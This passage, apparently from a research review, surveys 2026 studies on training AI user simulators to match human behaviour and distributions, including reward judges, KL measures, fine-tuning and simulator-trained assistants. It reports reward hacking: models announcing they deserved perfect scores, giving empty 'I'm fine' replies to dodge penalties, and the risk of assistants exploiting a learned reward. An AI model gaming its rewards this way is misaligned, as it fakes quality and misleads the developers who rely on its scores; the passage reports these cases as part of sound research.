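The reward stages account for most of the gains. Training on human data alone lowered the score of two of the three starting models, and combining it with the reward stages changed the result by only −0.3 to 2.1 points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the key step.

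That conclusion depends heavily on the benchmark. The reward stages trained on the same kinds of task the benchmark tests, and for tasks scored by an AI judge, the same judge set-up supplied both the rewards and the final scores. Several tasks, such as working out what a character in a story believes, also have correct answers. People get some of these wrong, so a model that always answers correctly scores well without answering as people do.

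A test outside the training tasks gave mixed results. Models played customers in 165 retail and airline tasks, and the researchers compared their behaviour with that of real people doing the same tasks. The reward stages raised the 8-billion-parameter model's overall score from 67.1 to 75.4 but lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's from 72.6 to 66.8. People scored 92.7, and DeepSeek-V3.1, a general-purpose model, scored 76.1. On the part of the test that measured reactions to the customer-service agent, the larger OdysSim model scored 93.2, close to people's 93.5. But the agent's success rate with this simulated customer predicted its success rate with real customers poorly, with a calibration error of 0.255 compared with 0.119 for DeepSeek.

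The rewards were also easy to exploit. In one social task, characters began announcing mid-dialogue that their relationship deserved a perfect score. They did this in 20–25% of cases until the researchers added a detector and a penalty. Another judge subtracted points for mistakes, so the model learned to give replies like "I'm fine", which contain almost nothing to get wrong. The researchers replaced that scoring and added rewards for matching the length and wording of real replies.

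### Humanlike answers and human distributions

A model's replies can each seem human even if, taken together, they don't resemble those of a population. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a model to pass as a particular person. An AI judge read the person's earlier messages, then a real reply and a generated one, and rated which was real on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 meant the generated reply seemed far more likely to be real. The researchers counted any score above 5 as 5, because in early experiments the model had learned to write replies that seemed more human than the real ones.

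In a test with 360 participants, people picked chat replies generated by the model trained with the new reward as the real ones 57% of the time, with a margin of error of 5 points. For SFT the figure was 49%. A model whose replies came from the same distribution as the real ones would score 50% with any judge, so the 57% score shows that the model trained with the new reward did not match that distribution.

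Narrowing can produce this result, just as it could have helped WebGPT beat the people it copied. If a judge in the tablecloth example assumes the more common answer is the human one, and guesses when both answers are the same, a model that always recommends salt passes as the human 70% of the time. A score of 50% doesn't prove a match either, since a model that repeats itself would also score 50% with a judge who can't tell the answers apart. Preference matching and MARA counteract this repetition.

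Wang and colleagues also report that a log-probability reward did worse than their own reward, which seems to contradict Gandhi and colleagues. But Wang and colleagues left out the SFT part of the log-probability objective because training was more stable without it. Their version rewarded useful thoughts without directly teaching the model to write the real replies, so it wasn't a full test of maximum likelihood.

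Comparing whole populations is a better test of a distribution. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They had a language model describe the user's behaviour in each of 5,000 real and 5,000 simulated conversations, sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters, and calculated the KL divergence between the real and simulated sets in both directions.

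On coding tasks, the divergence between two groups of real users was only about 0.025. The best of the 24 simulators, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had divergences of about 0.26 in both directions, so they missed real behaviour and produced behaviour that real users don't show to a similar degree. One of the closest competitors, at 0.27 and 0.26, was a version of HumanLM, an 8-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to match what people said. Rewarding a model for resembling people therefore doesn't have to ruin the distribution of its behaviour. On writing tasks, UserLM-8b came closest, with a forward KL of 0.39, but it had been trained on some of the same conversations.

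Population measures can also mislead. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that stopping simulated conversations too early could improve such a score, because it brought their lengths closer to those of real conversations, which were shorter. Developers can also adjust the population without retraining the simulator. The method in *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) extracts traits from real conversations and gives a sample of them to the simulator. This brought every simulator tested much closer to real coding users, while sampling from a general collection of invented personas did not.

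### Restoring a distribution by fine-tuning

If a post-trained model has become too narrow, more maximum likelihood training can widen it again. In September 2026, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They measured variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

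$$C(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)^2$$

For the people in the tablecloth example, the collision probability is $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. For a model that always recommends salt, it is 1, which is 1.92 times as high. A ratio above 1 means the model's recommendations have too little variety, and a ratio below 1 means they have too much.

The researchers fine-tuned four post-trained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers to three large surveys: the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. Each prompt gave a demographic group and a question. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to 1, but a small amount of fine-tuning worsened its ratio to as much as 2.2. With more than about 3,000 fine-tuning examples, all four models had median ratios within 10% of 1 on all three surveys.

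They also fine-tuned the models on people's solutions to programming problems. Two programs are almost never identical, so the researchers measured variety by how similar the programs' structures were. Both Qwen models began with more variety than people and both Gemma models with less, and fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

The collision ratio doesn't measure whether a model gives the right answers. A model that recommends detergent 60% of the time and salt 40% has a ratio of 1 even if most people would recommend salt. Skobelev and colleagues therefore also measured how much probability would have to move to match people's survey answers. The median fell from 32–76% to 6–11%. The remaining error was larger, at 19–28%, for respondents whose answers they hadn't used in training or validation, partly because many of those groups had only a few answers. This tests how well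 the models predict new people's answers, which is easier than predicting answers to new questions.

They also prove that a model close enough to the human distribution $p$ must have about the right variety:

$$|C(p) - C(\pi)| \;\le\; \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi)}$$

A forward divergence of 0.01 limits the gap to 0.1. The bound is much less useful for long answers, because divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 300-token program has a divergence of 3, which gives a limit of 1.7, but the gap can never exceed 1 anyway.

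More data has this effect only when the objective is to match the human distribution. In the tablecloth example, RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$ recommends detergent almost every time, however many comparisons people supply. Fine-tuning on people's answers would return salt to 60% of the model's answers. The model would then describe people accurately again, but its advice would get worse, since 70% of people prefer the detergent answer.

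### Training with quality labels

A model can keep both if it learns which answers people approve of as well as which answers they give. Each training text gets a marker for good or bad, and the model learns to predict all of the text by maximum likelihood. At use, the developer puts the "good" marker before the answer. By Bayes' rule, a perfectly trained model then samples from

$$\pi(y \mid \text{good}) = \frac{\pi(y)\, P(\text{good} \mid y)}{P(\text{good})}$$

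This has the same form as the reward-tilted distribution at $\beta = 1$, with the distribution of all the training text as the reference. Suppose a judge approves 70% of detergent answers and 30% of salt answers. The model then recommends detergent 61% of the time with the "good" marker and 22% of the time with the "bad" marker. Because 46% of all answers are labelled "good", choosing the "good" marker at random 46% of the time and the "bad" marker otherwise reproduces the original 60% share of salt answers. The same model can therefore describe people or give advice they are more likely to approve of.

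In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues tried this during pretraining, using automatic scorers instead of human judges to label text for toxicity, personal information and badly formatted code. Asking the models for good text cut the rate of unwanted content up to tenfold, and the models kept most of their general ability. The same year, Google labelled some of PaLM 2's pretraining text by toxicity, and Nvidia's SteerLM replaced the two markers with numerical ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and humour. In 2025, Pratyush Maini and colleagues tagged harmful text during pretraining so that the model could later be steered away from it.

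Ordinary labels shift the model's advice only slightly. Imitating RLHF at $\beta = 0.1$ would require a label meaning that ten independent judges all approved. Detergent would then make up 99.97% of the labelled answers, but only about 1% of all answers would get the label, so the model would have far fewer examples to learn from. The method also keeps bad behaviour available by design, which is useful for predicting people but risky if a user can find a way to request it.

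### Simulated users as a training environment

Developers can also give the two aims to two models. One learns by maximum likelihood to behave like users, including their vague requests and changes of mind. The other is an assistant that learns by reinforcement learning from conversations with the first. If $h$ is the user model and $r$ is the score for a conversation, the assistant's objective is

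$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{u_t \sim h,\; a_t \sim \pi}\big[r(u_1, a_1, \dots, u_n, a_n)\big]$$

Only the assistant $\pi$ changes during this training, so optimisation can't make the simulated users more agreeable.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the choice of user simulator matters. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with different simulators, all built from the same 14-billion-parameter model, and kept everything else the same. Some simulators were post-trained models prompted to play a user. Another was fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. AI judges supplied the reward.

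The researchers tested the assistants on 1,024 tasks from real users, each with a checklist of what a good answer should do. They also had AI judges score the assistants' conversations with a new simulator, fine-tuned on conversations from a different period.

| Simulator used in training | Checklist items satisfied | Score with the new simulator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 61.1 |
| Role-play | 53.6% | 73.0 |
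| Role-play after a real first message | 56.6% | 74.7 |
| Role-play with random personas | 57.7% | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned on users' messages | 61.5% | 82.8 |

When the simplest role-player acted as the user, the assistant trained with that role-player scored 88.5 and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7. Testing an assistant only with the simulator it trained with would have hidden nearly all of the difference. Using a larger model for role-play didn't make it significantly more useful for training, but increasing the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the share of checklist items satisfied from 60.7% to 64.8%.

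In the most important test, 283 people each worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side for at least five turns. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the original assistant 58% of the time. They preferred the assistant trained with role-play to the original 51% of the time, which is no clear improvement. In a direct comparison between the two trained assistants, the fine-tuned simulator's assistant won 57% of the time. This is good evidence that a realistic model of users helps to train an assistant that people prefer, at least for small assistants and writing tasks. However, the test included only the simplest role-player. The version with personas did better on the checklists, so its assistant might also have come closer to matching the fine-tuned simulator's assistant with real people.

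The fine-tuned simulator supplied the users' messages but not their opinions of the assistant. In October 2026, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues presented a simulator that produces both in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*. Before each message, it writes a private assessment of the assistant's last answer, including a thought and a rating from 1 to 5. WildChat doesn't record what users thought, so the team used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write nearly 240,000 assessments based on the conversations, then trained the simulator on them.

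The assessments made the simulators slightly better at predicting users' messages. For the 12-billion-parameter version, perplexity fell from 3.33 with ordinary SFT to 3.13. On 909 other conversations that people had rated themselves, this simulator's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.40, compared with 0.30 for a post-trained model of the same size told to play a user. The aims still conflicted somewhat. A simulator that learned only the ratings was the best at criticising the assistant when real users did, but its messages were the least realistic.

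Naous and colleagues then used a 4-billion-parameter simulator to train a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, which originally satisfied 28.8% of checklist items.

| Simulator | Source of the reward | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Separate AI judge | 39.8% |
| Role-play | Simulator's own ratings | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned, no assessments | Separate AI judge | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned, with assessments | Separate AI judge | 41.1% |
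| Fine-tuned, with assessments | Simulator's own ratings | 41.4% |

The differences between simulators are much smaller than in Suh and colleagues' experiment, and the last two rows are within the variation between repeated samples. The clearer benefit is that using the simulator's own ratings cut the computation by more than half. Nobody tested these assistants with real users. The ratings are a learned reward, so an assistant that optimises them can exploit mistakes in Gemini's guesses about what users thought, even if the simulator's messages are realistic.
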